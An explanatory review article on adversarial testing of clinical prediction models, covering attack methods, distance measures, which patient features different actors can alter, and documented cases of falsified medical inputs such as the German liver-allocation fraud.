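# Fixed and Alterable Features in Adversarial Tests of Clinical Prediction Models

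## What is an adversarial example for a clinical prediction model?

A clinical prediction model estimates a patient's diagnosis or future outcome from recorded data, such as measurements, demographic details and diagnosis codes. An adversarial example for such a model is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the model err without changing the correct answer. Researchers look for these inputs mainly to measure how easily a model fails, and they call the search an attack whether or not anyone has a motive to carry it out. They developed most of the methods on images, where a program can alter any pixel. Patient records are more restricted, because nobody can change a date of birth and only certain people can change a laboratory result or a diagnosis code. A test that treats every entry as alterable may therefore report failures that no patient or attacker could cause.

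Consider a small invented model that estimates the probability that a patient has type 2 diabetes. It reads five columns: age, sex, fasting glucose, systolic blood pressure and a diagnosis code for hypertension. One patient is a 58-year-old woman with a glucose of 118 mg/dL, a pressure of 138 mmHg and the hypertension code on her record. With sex stored as 1 for male and 0 for female, and the code as 1 for present, her row is (58, 0, 118, 138, 1). The model is a logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score

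$$z = 0.04(\text{age}-50) + 0.3\,\text{male} + 0.05(\text{glucose}-110) + 0.02(\text{pressure}-130) + 0.5\,\text{code} - 1.2$$

and converts it into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Her score is 0.18 and her probability 54.5%. The clinic has set a decision threshold of 50%, so the model flags her, and a glucose tolerance test confirms that she has diabetes. Now suppose that someone lowers the recorded glucose from 118 to 112. The score falls to −0.12, the probability to 47%, and the flag disappears. Her diabetes does not. The altered row is an adversarial example, and the difference between the two rows, 6 mg/dL in one column, is the perturbation.

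### The formal definition and its distances

Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a systematic review of 53 papers on attacks against models that read tables, give the usual definition. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ the original row and $y$ its true label. An adversarial example $x^{\text{adv}}$ satisfies

$$\|x^{\text{adv}} - x\|_p \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x^{\text{adv}}) \neq y.$$

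The budget $\epsilon$ is the greatest distance allowed between the altered row and the original. The formula compares the new prediction with the original label, which is valid only if $y$ is still correct for the altered row. For photographs, a small budget more or less guarantees this, since a picture of a cat still shows a cat after its pixels change slightly. For patient data, somebody has to check it separately. A patient with diabetes plainly still has it after a stored reading is corrected by 6 mg/dL, but some changes to her data would mean that her condition had changed too.

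The subscript $p$ specifies the distance measure. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three in common use. $L_0$ is the number of inputs that differ. $L_2$ is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. $L_\infty$ is the largest single change, regardless of how many inputs change. Below are the distances for three perturbations of the woman's row, each of which removes her flag.

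| Perturbation | $L_0$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose 118 → 112 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 47.0% |
| Glucose 118 → 114, pressure 138 → 134 | 2 | 5.7 | 4 | 47.5% |
| Hypertension code removed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 42.1% |

The choice of distance determines which of the two glucose changes is smaller. More awkwardly, deleting a diagnosis is a much smaller change under $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ than changing glucose by a few units.

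### Access and the standard attacks

How an attacker searches for an adversarial example depends on what they can see of the model. This access is one part of the threat model, which describes who might alter the input, what they know, what they can change and what they want. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) distinguishes three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs, which are probabilities under score-based access and labels alone under decision-based access. The woman's clinic could run a white-box test on its own model, whereas a person who sees only whether the flag appears has decision-based access. Some papers add a grey-box attacker, who might know the model's architecture but not its weights.

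Five attacks recur in the clinical literature. The oldest and simplest of them is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes the gradient of the model's loss, meaning how fast the error grows as each input rises, and then moves every input once, by the same amount, in the harmful direction:

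$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

For logistic regression, no other change within the same $L_\infty$ limit increases the loss more than this single step. It raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% on a model trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats smaller steps of this kind and, after each one, moves the perturbation back into an allowed set if it has left it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses that set to define formally what the adversary can do. In the paper's image experiments, the only limit is an $L_\infty$ budget. For patient data, the set can also require certain columns to stay fixed, often through a mask, which is a list of zeros and ones with one entry per column.

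*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest $L_2$ change that flips the predicted label, with no fixed perturbation budget. The algorithm treats the model as linear around the current input, moves the input to where that linear approximation would change the label, and repeats until the real model's prediction flips. The Carlini-Wagner attack also looks for a small change, but it minimises $\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot g(x+\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation and the penalty $g$ is zero or below exactly when the model gives the wrong answer that the attacker wants. A search over $c$ sets the balance between the two terms.

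HopSkipJump needs only the model's predicted labels. It starts from an input that the model gets wrong and moves it towards the original until it reaches the boundary between the two labels. From there it tries many small random steps, records which side of the boundary each one lands on, and averages the results to estimate the gradient, which it cannot access directly. It then takes a step, returns to the boundary and repeats the process, ideally getting nearer to the original each time.

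### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

Two figures summarise the outcome of a test, and both depend on which patients the tester counts. The attack success rate is the share of attempted adversarial examples that make the model err. Robust accuracy is the share of patients whom the model still classifies correctly under the most damaging changes the attack finds.

Suppose a clinic tests a model on ten patients. The model is right about eight of them on the unaltered rows, and the attack finds an adversarial example for six of those eight. The attack's success rate is 6 out of 8, or 75%, among the patients the model originally got right. The rate is 60% if the tester divides the six by all ten patients, and 80% if the tester also counts the two patients the model got wrong from the start. Those two errors needed no attack. Carlini and Wagner remark that when a classifier is only 80%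 accurate, an attacker who may pick the easiest wrong answer doesn't need to change anything in 20% of cases. Robust accuracy over all ten patients is 2 out of 10, or 20%, down from an ordinary accuracy of 80%.

Attack success rate and robust accuracy add up to 100% only if they share a denominator. A success rate of 75% among the eight means a robust accuracy of 25% among the eight, but subtracting 75% from 100% does not give the robust accuracy for all ten. The formulas in Dyrmishi and colleagues both divide by the total number of generated examples, so as written they always sum to one. The review nonetheless says that they do so only when every example starts from a correctly classified input. That condition also matters because an attack that flips the prediction can turn an existing error into a correct answer. A tester who then counts that patient as "still correct" overstates robust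 accuracy, because a real adversary would not have changed her row.

A low success rate may also reflect a feeble attack. Defensive distillation, a way of retraining a network to resist attacks, had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then broke the same defence on 100% of the images they tried. Any robust accuracy that comes from an attack is therefore an upper limit, which a better attack may lower. (An attack that breaks the rules of the data can err the other way, by counting failures that could not occur.)

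### Other things that people call robustness

In medicine, "robustness" covers much more than resistance to attack. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) sorted 274 records into eight concepts: adversarial attacks, accidental alterations of the input, missing data, label errors, class imbalance, feature selection, model specification, and shifts to outside data, such as another hospital's patients. Several of these could affect the woman's row without any adversary. Her glucose might be missing, the meter might misread it, or a hospital with an older population might adopt the model and find its estimates too low.

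Good results on one of these concepts are weak evidence of good results on another. Random error is the most similar to an attack, but the two still differ greatly. A meter that is off by 6 mg/dL reads too high as often as too low, so half the time the error strengthens the woman's correct flag, whereas an attack always shifts the reading in the direction that weakens it. Goodfellow and colleagues compared training on random noise with training on adversarial examples, using handwritten digits. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Networks trained on randomly perturbed images did about as badly, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise, while training on adversarial examples reduced the rate to 17.9%.

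There is comparatively little evidence about attacks on structured patient data. In the review by Balendran and colleagues, all the work on adversarial attacks concerned deep learning, and about 90% concerned deep learning models trained on images. The review somewhat undercounts this work because its search ended in March 2023 and it excluded papers that only proposed a new attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues sort the 53 papers on tabular data that they cover into general methods (24), cybersecurity (19), finance (5) and five other applications, none of them clinical. Balendran and colleagues suggest that images dominate because attacks aim to preserve how the data look to a person, which suits an image or a heart tracing better than a table.

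### Why the image recipe fails on a patient row

The size of a change is also harder to compare across clinical features than across pixels. Every pixel measures the same quantity on the same scale. Carlini and Wagner scale all intensities to between 0 and 1, so a change of 0.1 is the same amount of light anywhere in the picture. The woman's row contains years, milligrams per decilitre, millimetres of mercury and two yes-or-no entries. If the laboratory reported her glucose in mmol/L, the change from 118 to 112 mg/dL would measure 0.33 instead of 6, even though the patient and the model's answer would be the same.

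With a budget of 0.3, FGSM changes the woman's row to (57.7, −0.3, 117.7, 137.7, 0.7), and her probability falls to 47.7%. This is a success under the formula, but it makes her four months younger and gives her impossible values for sex (−0.3) and hypertension diagnosis (0.7). The changes to sex and hypertension account for almost nine-tenths of the fall in her score.

Image attacks can repair invalid values by clipping or rounding them. Clipping, described in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), forces each pixel back into its permitted range. Here it restores the woman's sex to 0, and the attack still narrowly succeeds. Carlini and Wagner round their altered pixels to the nearest of 256 brightness levels and report only a slight loss of quality. But a diagnosis code has only two levels, so rounding turns 0.7 back into 1, which returns the probability to 53.7% and undoes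 the attack.

Analysts commonly divide each column by its standard deviation before training a model, which removes the dependence on units. But rescaling does not account for what the columns mean. An attack will still use part of its budget to change age if that helps, and a small distance still does not guarantee that the correct answer is unchanged. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one column differs, the smallest change $L_0$ can register, but refusing the loan may now be the right decision.

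### Four classes of feature

A tester who wants realistic failures has to specify whether and how each feature can change. An immutable feature, such as blood type, is one whose true value nobody can change in the period considered. A feature is actionable if a specified actor can change it by specified means within a specified time. For example, if a hospital coder can add a hypertension code before the record closes, the code is actionable for that coder until then.

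A non-actionable feature is one that the stated actor cannot change. Every immutable feature is non-actionable, but so are some features that vary. Serum potassium shifts from day to day with diet, drugs and kidney function, but the coder cannot alter it if the laboratory's analyser sends the result straight to the record. Dyrmishi and colleagues group features that are "immutable by nature" with those that an adversary would find too costly or infeasible to manipulate. This grouping is harmless for a single attack, because neither kind of feature is changed. It becomes a problem when the tester considers a different actor, such as a patient, who cannot change their blood type but can change their potassium by skipping a prescribed diuretic.

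A derived feature is one that the system computes from other inputs, which can belong to different classes. Body mass index, for example, is computed from weight and height. An adult who weighs 81 kg and is 1.70 m tall has an index of 28. If an attack lowers the index to 26 without changing the weight, it implies that the patient has grown about six centimetres. Because an adult's height is fixed, the index can change only as much as the change in weight allows, and whether it is actionable depends on whether the actor can change the weight.

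## Which clinical inputs can be altered, and by whom?

Whether a clinical input is actionable depends on who wants to change it and how much time they have. Within a week, the woman in the diabetes example can lower her own glucose and blood pressure by eating differently or taking a relative's tablets, but she cannot edit her hypertension code. A hospital coder can change only the code. An intruder in the database can change all five columns. If 1 marks a column the actor can change, the mask for her row (age, sex, glucose, pressure, code) is (0, 0, 1, 1, 0) for the patient, (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) for the coder and (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) for the intruder.

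Each entry of the mask is a function $m_j(a, t)$ of the feature $j$, the actor $a$ and the time available $t$. It equals 1 if $a$ can, within $t$, change the value that the model receives for $j$. Time matters even for features that seem permanent. Blood type is fixed during an ordinary hospital stay, but it can change in the months after a stem-cell transplant from a donor with a different type.

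A feature marked 1 in the mask may still be alterable in only one direction. If the record system lets the coder add diagnosis codes but not delete them, the coder cannot remove the woman's existing hypertension code and so cannot lower her score.

### True state and recorded value

A model's inputs come from the record, so someone can alter them by changing the patient or by changing only the record. Nobody can change the woman's birth date, but a clerk can enter her birth year as 1973 instead of the 1968 on her passport. The record then gives her age as 53 instead of 58, which lowers her score to −0.02 and her probability to 49.5%, and removes the flag.

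If a clerk enters false data in a woman's record, her diabetes does not change, and neither does the correct prediction. But if she actually lowers her glucose through months of dieting, a lower prediction may be right.

When a feature is called "immutable", only its true value is fixed, and its recorded value may still be editable. A tester who holds age fixed because patients cannot get younger overlooks that anyone with the right password may be able to edit the age field. That omission is harmless if the threat model is a patient on a ward, but serious if it is an intruder.

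### Patients

Patients rarely have access to a hospital's models, but they supply some of the data, and telemedicine has increased that share. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security research on healthcare AI, suggests that a patient might falsify this data to get a false negative and avoid the stigma of a disease, or to get a false positive and move up a waiting list for surgery.

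There is good evidence that patients withhold information, though mostly for reasons unconnected with any model. Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, surveyed 4,510 American adults online in two samples, one with a mean age of 36 and the other aged 50 and over. In the younger sample, 81.1% had at some time withheld at least one of seven kinds of relevant information from a clinician, compared with 61.4% in the older sample. Those totals overstate the problem for prediction models, because respondents most often hid that they disagreed with the clinician's advice or didn't understand instructions, which models don't normally use as inputs. Other items, such as diet and medication, are plausible inputs. Between a fifth and a quarter of each sample had concealed an unhealthy diet, and 15.5%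 of the younger and 10.4% of the older respondents had deliberately not mentioned a medication.

Respondents usually concealed information because they feared being lectured. For about a third of the things they concealed, they also said they did not want the information in their medical record, which is closer to an adversary's motive. The survey asked whether people had ever concealed information, so its percentages do not measure how likely a given record is to be wrong. Neither sample was random.

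People have more reason to lie when an answer decides whether they get a drug. In the United Kingdom, the licence for weight-loss injections covers patients with a body mass index of at least 30, and overweight patients with a related condition such as high blood pressure. *The online pharmacies selling weight-loss jabs inappropriately* describes two undercover tests by Which?, a consumer organisation. In 2024, its testers got through several pharmacies' consultations by giving a false weight. Pharmacies then began to demand photographs. In the later test, the tester gave a true weight but falsely claimed to have high blood pressure. Four pharmacies sent the drug without checking, two asked for proof of the condition, and four refused a consultation without genuine details of a family doctor.

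Patients can also alter their photographs. According to PetaPixel's *British People Fatten Themselves With AI to Get Weight Loss Drugs* (2026), an ITV News reporter obtained the drug from three online pharmacies using photos she had edited to look heavier. A woman she interviewed said the editing took five minutes. In the United States, according to PhillyVoice's *When buying GLP-1 weight-loss drugs online, it's easy to bypass doctor consultations* (2026), a Yale researcher posing as an overweight man got prescriptions from 45 of 49 telehealth websites. Two-thirds of the sites prescribed without any contact with a clinician, so the patient's own answers were almost the only input.

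Most of these people were testers and journalists, so the reports show that the false inputs work but not how often real patients use them. The reports also don't mention a prediction model. The testers had to satisfy an eligibility rule and, on some sites, a prescriber. But when pharmacies began to check weight, a false blood pressure or photograph was still accepted, and the same could happen with a model if one input is checked carefully and several others are not checked.

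### Clinicians, coders and the people who pay them

Clinicians and coders can alter more inputs than patients can. They choose which tests to order, when to order them and which of several true diagnoses to record, so they can change a patient's row of data without entering anything false.

Discussion of attacks on medical models began with the financial motives for them. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), who knew of no earlier thorough treatment, described in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* who in American healthcare would profit from a wrong prediction. The country spent about $3.3 trillion on health in 2016, and one estimate put the cost of medical fraud in 2011 as high as $272 billion. An insurer's payment often depends on the diagnosis codes in the record, so some providers "upcode", or choose the codes that pay the most, while insurers spend millions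 on finding codes that the evidence doesn't justify.

Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers to start requiring an algorithm to confirm certain diagnoses before they paid. A provider would then gain by fooling the algorithm. An insurer would have the opposite incentive and might, for instance, turn mildly positive eye scans into negative ones to pay for fewer operations. A drug trial's sponsor might alter the scans a model uses to measure tumours, since the median cancer drug in one analysis had earned $1.67 billion within four years of approval.

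These scenarios were hypothetical, and the experiments used images. PGD, given full access to the models, reduced the accuracy of three classifiers, for eye, chest and skin images, to 0%. The argument applies to structured data mainly through billing codes, which many clinical models also use as inputs. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that upcoding is arguably already an attack on reimbursement algorithms, and that a future attacker could combine codes that are each truthful but together bring an abnormally high payment. A mask cannot represent this manipulation well, because the coder can use only codes that are true of the patient.

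Billing fraud is fairly common. Chang and colleagues cite a US Department of Justice action against 193 defendants, including 76 doctors, nurse practitioners and other medical professionals, over schemes that caused $1.6 billion in actual losses. Such prosecutions are evidence only of motive and access, because people can overcharge an insurer without fooling a model.

In Germany, doctors did falsify the inputs of a real prediction model, and they seem to have done it for reasons other than money. The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) predicts death within three months, and Germany has used it since 2006 to decide who should receive a donor liver first. Its three inputs are bilirubin, creatinine and the international normalised ratio (INR), a measure of how slowly blood clots. The standard formula, with bilirubin and creatinine in mg/dL, is

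$$\text{MELD} = 9.57\ln(\text{creatinine}) + 3.78\ln(\text{bilirubin}) + 11.2\ln(\text{INR}) + 6.43.$$

Dialysis removes creatinine from the blood, which would make a patient with failing kidneys look healthier. The rules therefore set creatinine to 4.0 for anyone who has had at least two dialysis sessions in the past week. For a patient with a true creatinine of 1.0, a false claim of dialysis adds $9.57\ln 4$, or about 13 points, moving the patient up the waiting list.

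Auditors examined the German transplant centres after reports of irregularities in 2012. *Experiences from six years of quality assured Model of End Stage Liver* (Hunold, Berg and colleagues, 2021) reports that four of 46 centres had committed serious violations, such as claiming dialysis that nobody had performed or manipulating blood samples. The German bioethics centre DRZE counts 24 liver programmes instead of 46 centres. Its *Inspections in German Transplantation Centers* names the four as Göttingen, Leipzig, Münster and the Rechts der Isar hospital in Munich, and reports that the examiners found signs of systematic and deliberate misstatement. The Leipzig clinic had wrongly registered 38 people as dialysis patients between 2010 and 2012, according to Medical Xpress (2013).

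Zeier (2021), in *The Silence of Organizations*, attributes the manipulation chiefly to the shortage of organs, along with competition between centres and obedience to department heads. Financial benefit was not a major reason. Manipulation was easy because transplant staff could write directly to the database of Eurotransplant, which allocates the organs, and few other people knew enough to notice a false entry. Treating doctors have since lost that access, and in most centres only transplant coordinators enter the data. The dialysis field was therefore actionable for a treating doctor in 2011 but no longer is, although dialysis itself has not changed. A court acquitted the Göttingen surgeon in 2015, holding that his alleged acts were not punishable at the time, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice later upheld the acquittal.

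These falsified rows fit the definition of an adversarial example because somebody altered them on purpose and the model overestimated the risk of death, while the patient's real prognosis stayed the same. The model was a published formula with three inputs, so the doctors had white-box access and needed no search algorithm. The altered values only had to look believable to whoever might check them, so the doctors could make changes as large as quadrupling creatinine, which is enormous under $L_2$ or $L_\infty$.

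An American case that prosecutors made public in February 2026 also concerns transplant records, but involves no prediction. A grand jury indicted a Houston surgeon on five counts of making false statements in patients' records, according to CBS News' *Renowned Houston surgeon allegedly faked records to block patients' liver transplants*. Prosecutors allege that the entries made five patients ineligible for donor organs without their knowledge. Three of them died. The surgeon's lawyer says he acted lawfully and in good faith, and the indictment gives no motive. Federal inspection documents, cited in Becker's Hospital Review's *Former Memorial Hermann transplant leader charged with falsifying records*, record an admission that he altered entries in the national transplant database as "shortcuts" to get patients safely transplanted.

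The disputed entries were criteria for matching donors to patients, and no risk score depended on them. According to Law & Crime's *Doctor blocked patients from organ transplants by 'manipulating' donor criteria*, one patient could accept a liver only from a 300-pound toddler. If that is right, the database accepted criteria that no real donor could meet.

Of these cases, then, only the German one is a deliberate attack on a prediction model, and that model was not a machine-learned one.

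### Devices, samples and intruders

Someone who interferes with a measurement can change a model's input without touching the database. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an eye doctor who sticks a printed pattern on a camera lens so that every image looks diseased. With structured data, the target would be a scale, a glucose meter or a tube of blood. The people with a motive would usually be patients or clinicians who want a particular result, and the manipulated blood samples in Germany are evidence that this happens. If someone dilutes or swaps a sample, the analyser can work perfectly and the stored number will match its reading, so an audit of the database alone would find nothing wrong.

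Intruders with write access can change more inputs than anyone else, but their motive for doing so is the least obvious. Chang and colleagues describe criminals who exploit hospitals' old operating systems and image archives to install ransomware, and malware that stopped Illinois hospitals from submitting insurance claims. These attacks target whole systems, and a criminal who wants a ransom gains nothing from lowering one patient's glucose by 6 mg/dL. A criminal working for a patient, an insurer or a hospital might. Chang and colleagues think insurers are likely to use other people in this way, because they may have the strongest financial incentive but little access of their own.

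### Chance error

Testers often use adversarial attacks to find out how much harm unintentional mistakes could do. After the scandal, the Leipzig laboratory began to check each MELD score before reporting it. Hunold and colleagues found that 193 of 7,270 scores (2.7%) failed the checks over six years, and identified no deliberate misreporting. The causes included missing or mismatched samples, blood from the wrong patient and anticoagulant drugs, which raise the INR. In several cases the laboratory discovered an anticoagulant that the request had not mentioned, so an incomplete medication list can hide a problem with another input, such as the INR.

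In 30 of the 193 cases, the patient was wrongly listed as having received dialysis, or enough of it to count. Correcting the entry reduced the median score from 33.0 to 22.5. These innocent errors affected the same field as the fraud, in the same direction and by a similar amount, so the motive cannot be inferred from the altered value alone. Only four requests contained the opposite error, so random noise that is equally likely to raise or lower a score would misrepresent the errors in this field.

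An attack would also misrepresent accidental error, because it finds the most harmful error regardless of how rare it is. The laboratory corrected the dialysis status in 34 cases, about one score in 214. Even if an attack could change the decision for most patients by altering that field, an accidental error would do so for fewer than one in 200.

### Twelve inputs and five actors

The table below applies these distinctions to twelve common inputs in a hospital where each actor has a week before the model runs. "True" means the actor can change the patient's actual value, "Record" means the actor can change only the value the model receives, and "No" means the actor can change neither. The entries are judgements about ordinary practice, and would differ for a hospital with different access rules.

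| Input | Patient | Clinician or coder | Device or sample tamperer | Intruder with write access | Chance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Record: gives a false birth date if nobody checks papers | Record: edits the registration details | No: no instrument measures it | Record: overwrites it, though other documents hold the date | Record: a typing slip |
| Sex recorded | Record: states it at registration | Record: enters or edits the field | No: no instrument supplies it | Record: overwrites it, though sex-specific tests may contradict it | Record: a click on the wrong option |
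| Race recorded | Record: picks the category on the form | Record: may assign a category by sight | No: no instrument supplies it | Record: overwrites it, with little to contradict it | Record: a guess, or a form with no fitting category |
| Genotype | No: staff take the sample | Record: mislabels the sample or orders no test | Record: swaps the sample | Record: overwrites it, until someone repeats the test | Record: a mix-up of tubes |
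| Blood type | No: staff take the sample | Record: mislabels the tube | Record: swaps the sample | Record: overwrites it, though earlier results may contradict it | Record: blood from the wrong patient |
| Past diagnosis | Record: hides or invents one at a new clinic | Record: adds or omits a code | No: a person enters it | Record: adds or deletes codes | Record: the wrong code from a list |
| Family history | Record: is often the only source | Record: skips the question | No: a person enters it | Record: overwrites it, with little to contradict it | Record: a lapse of memory about a relative |
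| Smoking answer | True: stops for the week. Record: answers falsely | Record: copies an old answer | No: unless a breath test supplies it | Record: overwrites it, though clinic notes may contradict it | Record: an outdated answer |
| Weight | True: drinks more or less water. Record: misstates it online | True: gives fluids or diuretics. Record: enters a false figure | Record: misadjusts the scale | Record: overwrites it, though a large jump stands out | Record: pounds in a kilogram field |
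| Glucose | True: eats, fasts or takes insulin | True: gives insulin or glucose | True: tampers with an insulin pump. Record: tampers with the meter | Record: overwrites it, and normal variation hides small changes | Record: a meter error, or a meal before a "fasting" test |
| Creatinine | True: raises it slightly with a large meat meal | True: gives or withholds fluids. Record: claims dialysis | Record: dilutes or swaps the sample | Record: overwrites it, though related tests may contradict it | Record: a wrong dialysis entry |
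| Medication list | True: starts or stops a drug. Record: leaves one out | True: prescribes or stops a drug. Record: fails to update the list | No: a person enters it | Record: overwrites it, though pharmacy records may contradict it | Record: an old drug still on the list |

For seven of the twelve inputs, from age to family history, no actor can change the true value within the week. But for all twelve, at least one actor can change the value the model receives. The actors can't simply be ranked from weak to strong, because the intruder can alter every field but no true values, while the patient can alter her real glucose in a way that no check on the database would detect.

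### Age, past diagnoses and race

A recorded age can be wrong in either direction, but a person's true age rises only as time passes. People do have some control over when a model assesses them. A 53-year-old with the example woman's other values scores −0.02, just below the clinic's threshold. A year later, with those values unchanged, she scores 0.02 and the model flags her, so she could get flagged by postponing her appointment by a year. In tests that allow slow changes, an attack that includes two years of weight loss should also add two years to the patient's age.

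A patient can acquire a new diagnosis but cannot undo a past one. If the woman's blood pressure returns to normal, she will still have had hypertension. Removing the hypertension code lowered her predicted probability more than either of the glucose changes in the earlier comparison, so an attack that ignores the direction of change is likely to select it. Only someone who edits the record could remove the code, and the tester has to check whether it was right, because deleting a mistaken diagnosis is a correction.

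Recorded race is harder to classify because it is not measured. The value depends on who fills in the form, which categories the form offers and sometimes how staff perceive the patient. Its use in medicine is also disputed. A common formula from 2009 raised the estimate of kidney function by about 16% for patients recorded as Black, and in 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a version without race. If an attack changes only the race column and the prediction flips, the model has treated two patients with identical measurements differently. Whether that is a failure depends on whether adjusting for race was justified, which the attack cannot show.

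### What attack studies assume

Researchers have concentrated on a narrow set of threats. Chang and colleagues collected 101 security articles on healthcare AI from the previous ten years and found that 43.8% dealt with evasion, which means altering the input to a finished model. Only 8.2% dealt with attacks that make a model unusable. Diagnosis from images was the subject of 41.1%, while 2% dealt with predicting disease risk, the category closest to the structured models discussed here. Chang and colleagues also report that security and biomedical researchers differ over which attackers and technologies to study.

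Chang and colleagues' account of the actors shows why a realistic evasion attack is hard to specify. Patients control only the data they provide. Clinicians can alter inputs and query the model, but usually see only its outputs. The company that runs the model has full access to it, but security researchers typically assume that such a company might snoop on data, not tamper with it. For their evasion experiment on a model that interprets medical images, Chang and colleagues still chose a malicious company with white-box access, possibly working with clinicians to defraud insurers. The strongest attack cut accuracy on 100 correctly classified images to 5% or less. That result applies to a company and clinicians working together, and a clinician working alone would not have had the model's gradients.

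Chang and colleagues also ran an experiment on structured data in which they held some features fixed. The model predicted deaths in intensive care from 17 features. They tested a backdoor attack, in which the attacker corrupts part of the training data so that a hidden pattern in a later patient's row triggers the wrong prediction. They added the pattern only to numerical features that can change during a stay, such as blood pressure, because a patient's sex and height should not change. With logistic regression, corrupting 1% of the training data was enough for the backdoor to work 94% of the time.

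The attacker in this experiment was a criminal who had planted a virus in the data storage system and could presumably have changed height as easily as blood pressure. Chang and colleagues left height alone because an unrealistic pattern would be easy to detect. Their mask therefore reflects which changes would escape detection rather than which inputs the attacker could access, so it is right only for hospitals that look for unrealistic patterns. The report of a 300-pound toddler in the Houston case suggests that testers should confirm that such checks exist before relying on them.

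## How are fixed features and other rules built into an attack?

A tester who has settled which features an actor can change must still make the attack leave the others alone. Mathov, Levy and colleagues (2020), in *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal*, define a valid adversarial example in a way that does this and also excludes rows that no real patient could have. Let $I$ be the set of immutable features. For a patient with true label $y$, an altered row $x^*$ is valid if

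$$P(X = x^* \mid y) > \theta \quad \text{and} \quad x^*_i = x_i \ \text{ for every } i \in I.$$

The second condition holds the immutable features at their original values. If the test has a stated actor, $I$ should contain every feature that is non-actionable for that actor.

The first condition requires the whole altered row to be more probable than a threshold $\theta$ among people with the same true label. It excludes a patient with 1.5 previous pregnancies. It also excludes a patient with a systolic blood pressure of 95 and a diastolic pressure of 100. Each reading occurs in real patients, but the two can't occur together, because systolic pressure is the highest pressure during each heartbeat and diastolic is the lowest.

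Nobody knows the true probability of a complete patient record. Mathov and colleagues suggest estimating it with a generative model or a Bayesian network. Even with a good estimate, the threshold is hard to choose, since almost every record is unique once a table has a hundred columns. A high threshold will reject the records of some real patients with unusual results.

### An algorithm that skips immutable features

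Clinical models are often built from decision trees, which have no useful gradient. Mathov and colleagues therefore train a neural network on the same task and attack that instead, hoping that the examples will also fool the original model. The first part of this surrogate network converts each row into a short list of numbers, in which similar rows should lie close together. The attack then runs a loop:

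1. Find the feature with the most influence on the surrogate's error, ignoring immutable features and any feature already chosen, and add it to the chosen set.
2. Compute a step that increases the error while keeping the converted row near the original one.
3. Apply the step to the chosen features only.
4. Project every value onto the nearest legal value for its column.
5. Stop if the predicted label has changed or the limit on altered features is reached. Otherwise, start again.

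Take the woman from the diabetes example, whose score is 0.18, and suppose that she is the actor. Age, sex and the hypertension code are off limits, so the loop chooses between glucose, with a weight of 0.05, and blood pressure, with a weight of 0.02. It picks glucose. A step from 118 to 114.3 mg/dL lowers her score to just below zero, the projection rounds the value to 114, and the loop ends with one altered feature and a score of −0.02. (The printed pseudocode selects the largest signed gradient, which in this case would be that of blood pressure. The description in the text, the feature with the most impact, requires the largest in absolute size.)

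The projection in step 4 ensures that each value is legal on its own, but the values may be impossible together. For example, it would accept a systolic pressure of 95 with a diastolic pressure of 100. Keeping the converted row near the original makes such combinations less likely but does not rule them out. Mathov and colleagues leave for future work the question of how well the attack preserves the relations between features. They report that the attack changed the surrogate's prediction for 94.4% of 500 intensive-care patients. The altered rows satisfy the condition on immutable features, but may not satisfy the one on probability.

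### How a mask changes the shortest attack

With a mask $m$ and a perturbation $\delta$, the altered row is $x + m \odot \delta$. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, so the zeros in $m$ cancel any change to a fixed feature.

For a linear model, the effect of the mask has an exact formula. Suppose a patient's score is $s$ above the decision threshold and the model's weights are $w$. Moving the row by a distance of 1 under $L_2$ lowers the score most if the movement is in proportion to the permitted weights, and the score then falls by the length of those weights, $\|m \odot w\|_2$. The shortest change that flips the answer is therefore

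$$\frac{s}{\|m \odot w\|_2}.$$

Two invented models use age, blood pressure and cholesterol, each standardised so that one unit is one standard deviation. Both score a patient 0.65 above the threshold.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for age, pressure, cholesterol | 1.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0, 0.6, 0.8 |
| Length of all the weights | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Shortest change, everything free | 0.5 | 0.65 |
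| Length of the weights without age | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Shortest change, age fixed | 1.3 | 0.65 |

Model A looks weaker than model B when the attack may alter every feature, but with age fixed, changing A's prediction takes twice as large a change to the input as changing B's. The ranking also reverses under $L_\infty$, where the smallest such change is $s$ divided by the sum of the absolute values of the permitted features' weights. This is 0.34 for A and 0.46 for B when every feature may change, and 0.93 for A and 0.46 for B when age is fixed.

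The difference is easier to see in clinical units. Suppose one standard deviation is 13 years for age, 20 mmHg for blood pressure and 40 mg/dL for cholesterol. The unrestricted attack on model A makes the patient six years younger and lowers her blood pressure by only about 2 mmHg and her cholesterol by 6 mg/dL. If her age must stay the same, the attack has to lower her blood pressure by about 16 mmHg and her cholesterol by 42 mg/dL. Against model B, reductions of 8 mmHg and 21 mg/dL are enough under either rule, because B does not use age.

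The ranking with age fixed is right for a patient, and the unrestricted ranking is right for an intruder who can overwrite the age column.

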